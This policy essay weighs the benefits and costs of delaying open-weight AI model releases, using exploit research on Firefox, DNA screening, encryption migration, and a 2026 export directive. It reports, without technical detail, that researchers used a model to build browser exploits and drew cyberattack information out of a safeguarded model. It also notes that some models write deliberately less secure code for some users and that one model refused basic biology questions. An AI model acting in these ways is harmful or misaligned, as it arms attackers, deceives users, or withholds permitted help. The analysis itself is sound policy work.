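A fix also shows attackers what was wrong with the old code. In an open-source project, anyone can often read the fix before the update containing it reaches users. Building an attack in that interval used to take rare expertise or access to a frontier model, so few attackers could do it.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe Epoch AI's test of whether an attacker with few resources could now build such exploits with GLM-5.3. The model successfully attacked all six Firefox releases published between 17 September and 26 October, using only information that was public when each one came out. An attacker could have stolen files and saved passwords from a user, who only had to open a web page. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours for each attack, and the fastest attempt took 12.

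The cost of about $1,000 per attack excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including building a realistic test environment. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also relied on a second flaw that was not yet public. The researchers reported it, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. But no company hosting GLM-5.3, including Z.ai, blocked any of the work, and the researchers expect the threat to grow as open models improve.

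Closed models could already build attacks from software fixes. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of 18 Firefox fixes and from 8 of 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. Anthropic's public models could also build some with their safeguards turned off. After the open release, users no longer had to go through a company that could refuse the request or close their account.

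Attackers already move quickly after a flaw becomes public. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) reports that one attacker built a working exploit within nine hours of disclosure and used it against government customers. Digital Today describes two other cases in which attacks began after about 10 and 20 hours. Even weekly updates can leave users exposed for several days, and a business that takes a month to install updates is exposed for far longer.

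In the last weeks before defenders expect an open release, getting people to install existing updates is probably more valuable than publishing a large batch of new fixes that will not reach them in time. A fix that is public but not installed may be more dangerous than a flaw nobody has found, because it shows attackers where the problem is. Ament and colleagues also advise developers to keep security fixes private until they can ship them and to move fixes from test versions to final releases faster.

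Changes of this kind are among the best uses of a delay because they continue to help after it ends. Fixing one flaw removes one way in, but a company that learns to ship every fix within days is also better protected against flaws its developers have not yet introduced. Some of the experts Axios consulted were more pessimistic. They expected defenders to see gains from AI two to three years after attackers automate their work, a gap much longer than any likely delay. The rise in disclosures at the Glasswing firms suggests that the largest software makers can benefit sooner, but most organisations that only use software have not changed as fast.

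### Defenders outside the programme

All twelve launch partners are headquartered in the United States. Anthropic has not named the roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries that it added in June, so outsiders cannot check which sectors it left out. Anthropic turned to industrial systems later. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*, reported in October that a new programme was working through 11 security firms to bring Claude to defenders of operational technology, the computers that run factories, power stations and water plants.

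Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* says that the company's free service for open-source projects accepts established projects with a critical effect on security, and is designed for maintainers who can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. This is sensible, since unchecked reports would overwhelm an overworked volunteer. But a neglected, widely used program, whose flaws may be the easiest to find, is unlikely to benefit unless someone pays for help with the fixes.

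Excluding Chinese firms can also leave people in other countries exposed. Tenda and TOTOLINK make routers, and criminals take over large numbers of routers and cameras to build networks for attacking others. In Mosk's data, attackers exploited about 1.6% of the Chinese firms' vulnerabilities, compared with 2.4% for the Glasswing firms, so attackers do target these products. A government may have good reasons to keep a powerful hacking model from companies under Chinese jurisdiction, but it could still have someone else find and report flaws in the routers its citizens use at home.

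Independent researchers, who look for flaws in companies' products in return for rewards, had no access either, and they appear to have shifted some of their effort to code that the programme did not cover. Mosk followed 7,237 of them. A researcher who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code in 2024 reported 57% fewer flaws in that code after the launch, relative to a researcher with no such history, and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' code. Researchers with that history were no more likely to stop work altogether.

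This shift gives firms without access only a little of the benefit. Most of these researchers find few flaws, so the fall is about one flaw every two years even for those who had specialised in the Glasswing firms. Some of the fall may also have begun before the launch. A hospital or small software company cannot rely on displaced researchers to do what Mythos Preview did for Microsoft.

Open models can also help these defenders. Axios reported in August that, according to a new disclosure site, Z.ai's GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high-severity. That is the company's own count, and it does not show how many of the flaws have been fixed. Still, anyone can use the same models without applying to a developer for access. Restricting American weights denies a similar tool to every defender the developer has not selected. The government can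 reduce this harm by widening access during the delay, starting with organisations that have the staff to fix the flaws they find, and by paying for staff at critical organisations that do not.

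## Defences that take years to build

Some defences against AI misuse depend on new laws, factories or equipment and take years to build, while a software fix takes months. A short delay in an open release can help with these slower defences even if it seems almost worthless, depending on how long they take and whether they protect anyone before they are finished.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. A release restriction acts on the second stage, while adaptation, as the paper defines it, takes the spread of the capability as given and acts on the last three. Society can make the dangerous use harder or less worthwhile (avoidance), stop the attempt from succeeding (defence),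 or limit the damage after it succeeds (remedy). Against attacks on power grids, for example, governments can agree to bring attackers to justice across borders, and operators can strengthen their defences with AI and keep spare capacity and repair plans ready.

### Screening orders for DNA

A would-be attacker who learns from an AI model how to make a virus still needs the genetic material, and companies sell synthetic DNA to order. Screening those orders is therefore a form of avoidance. It would help no matter how far open models lag behind closed ones in biology, a gap nobody has measured well.

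On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a national DNA screening policy, 15 months after the deadline set by executive order. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation in Washington, sets out the terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers and check every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, for dangerous sequences. Benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA inside a laboratory, must run only jobs that a verified screening program has authorised, apart from limited offline use.

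The policy leaves several gaps. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warns that someone could order shorter fragments from several companies and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University adds that the policy covers only new synthesisers, not the many already in use. It also doesn't cover privately funded buyers. NTI wants Congress to pass a law early in the session that begins in January 2027 to cover every supplier, with rules due within a year of enactment. Even on that timetable, the rules might not exist until 2028.

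*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of DNA suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to spot dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Because almost a fifth of suppliers could still fail to screen, it also wants attackers to be unable to tell which ones those are. Foreign suppliers are a further problem, although Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that they may adopt screening to keep their access to the American market.

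Money can shorten some of these delays. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has to write the standards and test the screening programs, and Drew Endy of Stanford University told *Science* that it has a great deal to do in a short time with no certainty of funding. A government could also pay laboratories to trade in their old synthesisers, whereas the policy only encourages manufacturers to arrange trade-ins. Money does much less to speed up legislation. The White House lost 15 months by missing its own deadline, about three times the gap between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, so meeting that deadline would have gained more time for this defence than any plausible restriction on weights.

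### Detecting outbreaks and making vaccines

If efforts to avoid an outbreak fail, the next task is to notice it early. *Transforming American Biosecurity* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) calls the American system "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain kinds of threats. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats the Covid-19 pandemic as a test that existing monitoring failed.

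The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention set up a national system for testing sewage in September 2020, and 17 months later it had more than 400 sampling sites. That was fast, but a pandemic was under way, emergency money was available, and the system tested for a virus that scientists already knew. Finding an unfamiliar pathogen requires staff to sequence much more of the genetic material in each sample and interpret the results. Funding can provide sites and sequencing machines quickly, but training staff takes longer.

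Vaccines follow a different timetable, because nobody can develop one for a new pathogen before it appears. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain and the United States authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine 11 months later. Earlier vaccines had often taken ten years or more. Development was faster this time partly because the American government paid for doses and factories before anyone knew which vaccines would work, and partly because scientists had already spent years studying related coronaviruses. But more money could not have shortened the three weeks between the two Pfizer doses, or the two months of safety data that American regulators wanted after the last dose.

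Delaying an open release by five months would give governments time to prepare factories that can switch between vaccines and to fund research on whole families of viruses. This might make the next vaccine quicker, though it would not take five months off those 11. Governments could also stockpile protective equipment, which works even against unidentified pathogens, and vaccines for known pathogens such as smallpox. Toner thought in 2025 that models were already close enough to helping novices make known pathogens for preparation to begin. A restriction in 2027 would therefore extend a warning period that started about two years earlier.

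### Hospitals and industrial equipment

Hospitals and factories run equipment that was not designed for frequent updates. NIST estimates that industrial control components, the computers that open valves and run turbines, last about 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office computers. Operators often have to wait for a planned shutdown to update a component, and then test that the plant still runs safely. A hospital may be unable to update a scanner until the manufacturer approves the change.

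The WannaCry attack of May 2017 shows how little a short warning can achieve. WannaCry was a self-spreading program that locked computers and demanded a ransom. It disrupted at least 81 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England, although Microsoft had published a fix for the underlying flaw 59 days earlier. A restriction gains slightly less time, 52 days, in the middle case of the earlier example.

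But the same attack also supports the case for delay. Britain's National Audit Office found that the trusts could have protected themselves by managing their internet-facing firewalls properly, whether or not they had installed the fix. An organisation can do that in weeks. It can also disconnect equipment that does not need the internet, make backups that an intruder cannot reach, and practise running a ward on paper. These steps make an attack less likely to succeed or reduce the harm if it does, so even a delay too short to replace old equipment can be useful.

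Money speeds up this work where operators lack staff or spare machines. A plant with a second controller can update one while the other runs. Regulation also matters. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, want infrastructure providers to meet stronger cybersecurity standards as AI-assisted attacks improve. Standards written during a delay would mostly affect equipment that operators buy after the delay ends.

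### Replacing the internet's encryption

Secure websites, bank transfers and software updates rely on mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. A large quantum computer could solve some of them, so NIST has published post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. Moving to these standards means finding every program and device that uses the old methods and changing or replacing it.

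The American government had planned to take years over this. An executive order of June 2026, published in the Federal Register (2026), gives agencies 54 months, until the end of 2030, to convert their most important systems for key establishment, the step in which two computers agree on a secret key. They have 66 months, until the end of 2031, for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program. Even a pilot project on some of NIST's own systems has until the end of 2027.

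On 2 December, ONCD, NSA, and CISA, the three federal offices that lead on cybersecurity, announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The offices saw no immediate and widespread threat but called for a rapid upgrade. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that each had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies are withholding their methods, have restricted access to the findings, and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They also brought their own migration forward from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier.

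Anthropic and OpenAI are gaining time by keeping a discovery secret, which takes nothing away from users of open-weight models. The secret lasts only until somebody else finds the same weaknesses, and both companies acknowledge that "American labs are not the only research labs". The announcement may help rivals, who now know there is something to find. If a developer published the weights of a model with the same mathematical ability, anyone could search for the weaknesses without the safeguards that the two companies are adding. This is a good reason to delay releasing such a model's weights, provided that no equally capable foreign model is about to appear.

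Some defenders would benefit from the delay much more than others. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) has the support of eight large technology companies but sets no common deadline. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish the transition within seven months of the statement. Google aims for 2029, according to Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026), which also quotes a security executive's warning that critical infrastructure will struggle most because it lacks money and staff. Money can pay for inventories, engineers and new hardware. Some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (2026), so one of the cheapest steps is to stop buying it. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for national security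 systems must use quantum-resistant methods.

Secrecy also makes the defenders' work harder. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) objects that the government will not identify the affected encryption, and argues that panic is an expensive way to upgrade computer systems. An operator who does not know which methods are weak cannot upgrade the most exposed systems first. Naming the methods would help that operator, but attackers would also learn where to look.

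Delay cannot permanently protect encrypted data that adversaries have already copied. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the National Security Agency (NSA) warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt it later. If a spy recorded a message in 2026, using stronger encryption for new messages in 2027 will not protect the old one. Holding back a code-breaking model postpones the day when the spy can read it, which may be enough for next month's troop movements but not for medical records.

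### What five months is worth

Suppose a defence takes 24 months from first warning and gives no protection until it is complete. If open release would otherwise have been immediate, the public is exposed for all 24 months. A restriction that gains five months cuts that to 19, a reduction of about a fifth. In general, the exposed period is

max(0, time to build the defence − time from warning to open release)

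The same five months cover very different shares of the defences described above, if each finishes on schedule.

| Defence | Time needed | Share covered by five months |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own migration, from their statement | Up to 7 months | About 70% |
| DNA screening for federally funded buyers, from the original deadline | 26 months | 19% |
| Federal migration for key establishment, from the executive order | 54 months | 9% |
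| Replacing industrial control equipment at the end of its life | 10–15 years | 3–4% |

These shares are too low for any defence that starts to work before it is complete. Suppose the 24-month project extends protection at a steady rate, so that half of the people are covered after 12 months. With immediate release, total exposure equals 12 months with nobody protected. A five-month delay reduces this to about 7.5 months, a cut of 37% instead of 21%, because it removes the months when the fewest people are protected. Hospitals improving their security one by one might follow this pattern. DNA screening fits it less well, since an attacker who can identify the one supplier that does not screen is barely hindered by screening at all the others.

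Cutting the exposed months by a fifth would also not necessarily cut attacks by a fifth. Criminals may take a while to learn to use a new model, so the first months after release may be the least dangerous, and postponing them would then achieve less. But for a catastrophe such as an engineered pandemic, even a modest cut in the chance of an attack could be worth a great deal.

### One delay and repeated delays

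Restricting one model stops working once another developer publishes a model with the same capability, so a government would have to restrict every comparable domestic model until the first foreign equivalent appeared.

Repeating the policy for each new capability lets defenders see each one early, but the delays do not accumulate. Five restrictions of five months each would delay each of five capabilities by five months, not 25.

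New threats can arrive faster than defenders can deal with them. Suppose a dangerous advance appears every six months and each needs its own 24-month defence. If defenders can work on all of them at once, four defences are unfinished at any time. Attackers can exploit all four gaps if there is no lead, and about three on average if there is a steady five-month lead, because each gap is then open to them for 19 months instead of 24. If defenders have only enough people to build one defence at a time, they finish one every two years while four new threats arrive, so the backlog grows by three. A lead delays attackers' use of each advance but doesn't slow that growth.

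Defenders need measures that work against several advances, rather than a longer list of separate projects. Engineers who make encryption easy to replace, for example, prepare for weaknesses that nobody has found yet. This may matter even for the new standards. Otto reports that research Anthropic published shortly before the NSA's warning weakened the mathematics behind two of them, without a practical break, and left the company "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. If an organisation records where all its encryption is during the present migration, it can make the next change much faster.

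## Counting the cost to domestic firms and users

A restriction harms some firms and users far more than others. To estimate the total harm, a government has to work out who would have sold or used the withheld model, what they will do instead, and how long they will have to go without it.

### Who pays

Release limits most directly hurt developers that publish weights. These developers give the weights away and earn money by hosting the model, adapting it for customers or selling the computing power to run it. Open models also go out of date quickly. Z.ai replaced GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3 after about ten weeks, so a model held back for three months may be outdated by the time it is released. Amazon could absorb such a loss on Ergo because it has other income, but a start-up like Thinking Machines, whose first model was open, might not be able to.

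Other firms build on the weights. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* names Together AI and Fireworks, which host open models for paying customers, as do Amazon and Microsoft. If a developer can't release a model's weights, these companies can usually offer the next best open model, and their customers can adapt that one. They lose the difference in quality and any work they have to redo. A bank or defence contractor that refuses Chinese models loses more, because its next best option may be a much weaker American model.

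Researchers need weights to study what happens inside a model, or to repeat an experiment on a model that nobody can change or withdraw. Their loss rarely appears as lost revenue, so an official would have to measure it by counting delayed projects. Giving vetted researchers early access would reduce the loss. Some defenders also need a model they can run privately, as Hugging Face's security team did in July. If a government has already subtracted their lost defensive work from the benefits of the delay, it should not count it again as a cost.

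Restricting the release of weights may cost developers that sell access to closed models nothing, and could even help them. The Manhattan Institute notes that the leading laboratories withhold the weights of even their older models, partly for fear of distillation. When weights are public, any company with servers can offer the model, and competition among hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. A rule that removes an American open model therefore removes a cheap competitor, although the Chinese ones remain. Officials should be cautious when a closed developer tells them that a restriction would cost the industry little.

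### Estimating the loss

The basic calculation is

cost = m × D + L

where m is the net loss per month to domestic firms and users, D is the number of months the rule holds the model back, and L is the value of later losses from users who move to foreign models and stay there. D can be longer than the delay gained. If a foreign equivalent appears after two months and the government keeps the rule for six, defenders gain two months and firms pay for six.

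Suppose a developer expected to earn $10 million a month from a new open model. Without it, customers will still spend $6 million a month on the developer's older models, so the developer loses $4 million in monthly revenue. Half of that would have paid for computing and staff that the developer can use for something else, so the net loss is $2 million. Suppose also that 200 firms would each have saved $10,000 a month by using the new model instead of their best alternative, a further loss of $2 million. The monthly cost, m, is then $4 million, and a three-month rule costs $12 million before any lasting losses.

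Now suppose customers worth a tenth of the expected revenue move to a Chinese model. They would have brought in $1 million a month, or $500,000 after costs. The table shows how the total changes depending on how many leave and how long they stay away after the rule ends.

| Customers who leave | Time away | Lasting loss (L) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 months | $3 million | $15 million |
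| 10% | 24 months | $12 million | $24 million |
| 30% | 24 months | $36 million | $48 million |

These figures are invented, but they show why switching deserves most of the attention. The rule lasts three months in every row, yet the total more than triples.

The cost estimate should use the same probabilities as the delay estimate. If there is a 30% chance that an American developer would have published the model, the government should multiply both the time gained and the cost by 0.3. A few costs remain even if nobody would have published, such as legal advice and investment that cautious backers put elsewhere.

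Adding up the losses that every affected developer reports would overstate the national loss, because some of that money goes to other American companies. If a customer buys access to an American closed model instead, the sale stays in the country, although the customer may pay more. If the customer rents a Chinese open model from Amazon or Microsoft, an American company still earns the hosting fee.

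Foreign competition has opposite effects on the two main parts of the cost. A good Chinese substitute reduces the loss to users, who can switch to it, but increases the loss to the American developer, because its customers can switch to the substitute.

### The 1987 estimate of what export controls cost

A panel of the American National Academies attempted a similar calculation during the Cold War, when the United States restricted sales of advanced technology to keep it from the Soviet bloc. American firms complained that they were losing business to foreign competitors whose governments were less strict. In *Balancing the National Interest* (1987), the panel estimated that in 1985 these controls cost the American economy about $9.3 billion and reduced employment by 188,000 jobs.

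The largest item was $5.9 billion in lost sales to other Western countries, compared with $1.4 billion in lost sales to the Soviet bloc. The rest covered paperwork, refused licences, reduced research spending and lost profits. This breakdown is the most useful part of the estimate for open-weight models. It suggests that most of the commercial damage from a control aimed at an adversary can come from losing sales to friendly customers, who have other suppliers and dislike the delay and uncertainty.

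The total is much less reliable. Lost sales differ from lost national income because the workers and factories would have produced something else, perhaps of slightly lower value. Adding lost profits and reduced research to lost sales risks counting the same money twice, because sales pay for both. The panel also estimated the wider effect on national output at $17.1 billion, so including knock-on effects nearly doubles the total.

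A company that loses a sale often does not know why, and it has a reason to blame a regulation it wants removed. The dollar was exceptionally strong in 1985, which made American goods expensive whether or not they needed a licence. An estimate for a single year also cannot show how many customers came back. Asking AI developers what a release restriction would cost them raises the same problems, so it is worth checking their answers against what customers actually did.

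### What users choose and what they pay

Chinese models already dominate the part of the market that a release restriction would affect. By February 2026, Alibaba's Qwen was the base for most new adaptations of open models. Adaptations are a better measure of use than download counts, because adapting a model takes some work, while an automated system can download the same file many times.

The best public figures on model use come from OpenRouter, which gives customers access to hundreds of models from different companies. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), on the personal site yage.ai, calculates each developer's share of the text that customers sent to models through OpenRouter in June. The table groups some developers together.

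| Developer | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| OpenAI and Google | 13.9% | 11.6% | 12.0% | 11.8% |
| Z.ai | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |

The five Chinese developers had about two-thirds of this traffic throughout the month. Their share of the world market may not match that, because OpenRouter attracts people who want to compare models and switch between them, while a large company is more likely to buy directly from one developer. The Chinese figures also include any closed models the developers offer. Z.ai's starting share cannot really have been zero, because the same analysis shows its older GLM-5.1 handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, which would be nearly 2%.

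Price explains much of the demand. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, puts the price of a million tokens of output at $3.48 for DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 for Anthropic's closed Fable 5. A firm that generates a billion tokens a month would pay $3,480 for V4 Pro and $50,000 for Fable 5.

The saving on a finished piece of work can be smaller than the difference in token price, because some models use more tokens to do it. *Quantitative Analysis* reports that GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used 16,000. If a token from GLM-5.2 costs a sixth as much as one from GPT-5.5, the work costs about 44% as much.

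What a restriction costs users depends on how the withheld American model compares with whatever they would choose instead, so these price gaps do not measure it. For a start-up willing to use DeepSeek, the difference in price may be close to zero. For a firm that cannot use Chinese models and has no adequate American open model, the difference may be most of the price gap between an open model and a closed one.

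Cheaper Chinese models can also be less secure. According to the Manhattan Institute, independent tests have found Chinese models far easier to jailbreak and hijack than American ones, and several write less secure code for some users than for others. In Reuters' *A new inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic*, some experts call the safety worries overblown because a firm can keep its data secure by running the model on its own servers or an American cloud. This addresses the worry that data will reach China, but it doesn't make the code the model writes any more secure.

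### How quickly users switch, and whether they stay

Users can switch quickly when a cheap, capable model appears. *Quantitative Analysis* cites research by RAND, an American policy institute, which found that Chinese language models' share of the global market rose from 3% to 13% within two months of the release of DeepSeek's R1. Chen and Soni reported for Reuters that the gains were largest in developing countries and in those with close ties to Beijing.

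Large corporations switch models slowly, while start-ups and smaller firms switch much faster. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst quoted by Reuters, expects "partial routing, not overnight replacement", with developers sending some tasks to a Chinese model and keeping an American one for the rest. The American developer loses only part of such a firm's business, but the firm has already done the work needed to switch, so it could move more tasks later.

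The June traffic figures suggest that many users have little loyalty to any model. Daily use of GLM-5.1 rose from about 63 billion tokens to 345 billion on 17 June, just as Z.ai was launching GLM-5.2, then fell to 31 billion by 20 June as people moved to the new model. If users leave a Chinese model that quickly, an American developer with a better one could win them back. This is a reason to expect L to be fairly small for customers who reach models through a service like OpenRouter.

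This reason is weaker for firms that have adapted a model to their own work. A company that has fine-tuned Qwen on its records, tested the result and trained its staff would have to repeat much of that work to switch to an American model. An official estimating L should therefore treat these firms separately from the others and ask them how often they have changed base models.

### The June 2026 directive

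In June 2026 the American government abruptly restricted access to two of the country's best models. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), this was the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models.

On 9 June, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a more heavily safeguarded relative of Mythos 5, which only selected customers could use. Amazon researchers then obtained information from Fable 5 about how to conduct a cyberattack, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model unless the company obtained a licence. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

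HSF Kramer, a law firm, writes that Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the technique had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. Anthropic was defending its own product, but it also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a clear process set out in law.

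On 26 June, Commerce let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards against the problem the Amazon researchers had found. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that access returned on 1 July, so Fable 5 had been unavailable for about 19 days. After its return, the new safeguards passed some routine coding requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, and users complained that Fable 5 refused basic questions about biology.

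### What the directive cost

Anthropic has not published a figure for its losses. Its share sale prospectus, as described in Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), lists the June controls as an example of government action that could happen again and harm the company's reputation. Anthropic also warns there of "material revenue losses", but that warning concerns February, when the president told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and the Defense Department named the company a supply-chain risk.

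The direct loss was probably modest. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, and *Quantitative Analysis* cites the research firm Forrester as judging that businesses had not yet built much on it. Customers could also switch to older Claude models. On OpenRouter, Anthropic's weekly traffic fell by about 5% between the week of the launch and the last week of June, from 5.95 trillion tokens to 5.63 trillion. That was still more than a fifth higher than in the first week of June, before the launch.

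*Quantitative Analysis* concludes that Z.ai took most of the share that Anthropic lost, but its figures support this only weakly. The combined share of the five Chinese developers fell slightly over the month, from 66.8% to 65.8%, so much of Z.ai's gain may have come from other Chinese companies. The data also cannot separate the effect of the directive from that of GLM-5.2, which began rolling out a day later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*.

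Later evidence has the same problem. Fable 5 had trouble attracting users in August, according to *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users*, but businesses were trying to spend less on AI, and GPT-5.6 was much cheaper. Anthropic's own Opus 5, a smaller and cheaper model launched in late July, had already overtaken Fable 5 in business spending. The directive had not driven away businesses that chose Opus 5 over Fable 5, since they were still buying from Anthropic.

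Some of the cost fell on those customers. A legal-technology company called Legion sued the government because its staff in Canada had lost access to Fable 5, and said the loss had significantly affected its business. Woodward and Rogoyski point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that businesses and governments in allied countries lost the models without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. Vaziri, Dekate and Sklavounakis, of the research firm Gartner, advised companies to stop tying their most important work to a single model or provider. Firms that took this advice will keep paying each month for a second supplier after the 19 days are over.

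The directive also left other companies unsure what the law now covered. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology or source code, was not an export. The June letter treated remote access to a model as an export. By that reasoning, Commerce could require a licence for many AI products sold through the cloud, especially security tools.

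### How far the June case applies to open weights

The directive controlled hosted, closed models, so it is better evidence about the cost of sudden licensing than about the cost of delaying an open release. It took away a service that people were already using, whereas a release restriction withholds weights that nobody outside the developer has received, so no customer's system stops working. A release restriction also requires no nationality checks, which were the practical problem that turned a rule about foreigners into a worldwide shutdown.

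The lesson about advance notice does apply here. A developer that learns of a restriction on launch day has already paid for training, reserved computing capacity and made promises to customers. If the government publishes its criteria and tests the model some weeks before launch, the developer can plan around a delay, for example by launching a smaller model first.

Gordon quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant, who expected companies and governments to explore models from outside the United States, including capable Chinese open ones. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models as one way to guard against losing access to American services. If Washington sometimes cut off hosted models and also held back American open weights, foreign customers who wanted that protection would have a stronger reason to choose a Chinese model than under either policy alone.

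### Whether a restriction cedes the open ecosystem to China

The greatest harm that opponents of release limits describe is a loss of influence. When developers learn to use a family of models, build tools for it and train others on it, they make it more attractive to the next developer. Hedlin argues that American withdrawal from open models would also slow the spread of American safety methods. In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Williams (2026) warns that the American strategy of leading through frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. The Manhattan Institute says that Chinese laboratories are already the world's default source of open weights.

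The concern is reasonable, but a release restriction cannot have caused most of the loss so far, because the United States has not had one. Qwen became the most common base for new adaptations while American developers were free to publish, and Chinese developers already had their two-thirds of OpenRouter traffic before the June directive. The Manhattan Institute blames low Chinese prices and irregular American releases, which leave developers unable to plan for the next one. Meta retreated from open models after Llama 4 for commercial reasons.

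A fair test compares what would happen with the rule to what would happen without it. Suppose that American models' share of new adaptations would fall from 25% to 20% over the next year without the rule, and to 18% with it. The rule would then be responsible for two of the seven percentage points lost. Opponents who cite the full decline are describing a real problem, but lifting the rule would prevent only those two points of it.

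The size of the added loss would depend on what the rule covers. A rule limited to models that can hack about as well as Mythos Preview would probably not have held back any American open model in the summer of 2026. Most people who adapt a model need one that runs on modest hardware, and a rule aimed at the most dangerous models would mostly affect very large ones. A start-up in Nairobi that chooses Qwen because it is cheap and runs on its own computer would hardly notice a three-month delay to an American model that needs dozens of accelerators.

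Careful drafting can limit the loss further. The Diffusion Rule's control on closed weights, which BIS has since withdrawn, exempted any model less powerful than the best open-weight one, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. A release restriction could similarly exempt any model that adds no dangerous capability to what people can already download. American developers could then always release models that match the best Chinese open model, but not ones that exceed it in a restricted capability.

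The Manhattan Institute's remedy is compatible with such a rule. The institute proposes that Congress protect the leading laboratories from antitrust law when they cooperate on security, if they commit to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation, and a model that failed would presumably stay closed. The institute is in effect asking for more American open releases and for a check on the dangerous ones.

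The argument is stronger now that an American open model, Ergo, leads on some tests. A leading developer has its best chance of attracting users in the few months before a competitor catches up, and a restriction that lasts until the first foreign equivalent appears would take away those months. Smaller models in the same family could also lose users if the withheld model would have drawn people to try them.

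Repeated delays could do more damage than a single delay. A developer that expects the government to hold back each flagship model until a Chinese equivalent appears may decide that training open flagships is no longer worth the money. A narrow rule would then have much the same effect as the ban that Hedlin opposes. Nobody has measured how long or frequent the delays would have to be to discourage developers in this way, but the effect would probably appear in their investment plans before it appeared in their market share.

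## Weighing the time gained against the cost

A release restriction is worth having if the harm it prevents is greater than the cost it imposes. In symbols, a government should restrict if

H × R + G > c × L + S

On the left, H is the harm avoided in each month of delay, R is the delay gained in months, and G is the lasting value of defences that people finish in that time and would not otherwise have finished. On the right, c is the monthly cost to domestic firms and users, L is the number of months the rule runs, and S is the value of lasting losses, such as customers who move to foreign models and stay there. (In the earlier cost formula, L stood for those lasting losses.)

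Suppose G and S are zero, the rule costs $200 million a month, and it delays the first open release by two months. If the rule runs for twelve months, it costs $2.4 billion, so H has to exceed $1.2 billion a month to justify it. If the government lifts the rule after two months, it costs $400 million, and H has to exceed only $200 million a month. The threshold is six times higher for the longer rule because its last ten months add cost but no further delay.

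The $200 million figure is invented, and the thresholds change in proportion to it. The earlier example of one developer and 200 business users had a monthly cost of $4 million. At that cost, H would have to exceed $24 million a month for the twelve-month rule and $4 million a month for the two-month rule.

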